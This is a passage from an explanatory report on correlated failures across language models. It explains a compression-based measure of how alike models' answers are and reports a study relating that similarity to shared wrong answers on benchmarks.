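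The evidence on data and post-training is weaker. Changing the data recipe barely altered jailbreak failures in Chang and colleagues' small models. Goel and colleagues saw a stronger trend among instruction-tuned models, but their comparison did not hold the base model fixed. A provider's name is therefore weak evidence of independence, and closed developers disclose least about data and post-training, where differences might matter most.

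The models' ordinary answers may offer another clue. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compares 38 models by how well their answers compress together. A compression program needs less space for two texts that share patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x and C(xy) that of both texts joined, the distance between them is

distance = [ C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y) ] / larger of C(x) and C(y)

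If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance between them is 0.6. The researchers then scrambled the bytes in each answer, measured the distance again and removed the part of the original distance that the scrambled distance predicted. The remainder reflects how the models order their text rather than which characters they use.

One study measured how similar pairs of models' answers were, using 50 answers to each of the 100 Hivemind prompts, and compared this with the pairs' shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. Sorting pairs by embedding distance, which captures meaning, made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. Two models that express different ideas may therefore still make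 the same mistakes.

The signal is consistent but weak. The average rank correlation between this distance and shared errors was −0.22 after the researchers controlled for accuracy and embedding distance. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. The study did not test whether teams of dissimilar models perform better. Because the method needs no answer key, a customer could use it to choose which providers to test first, then count shared errors on their own questions before relying on any pair.
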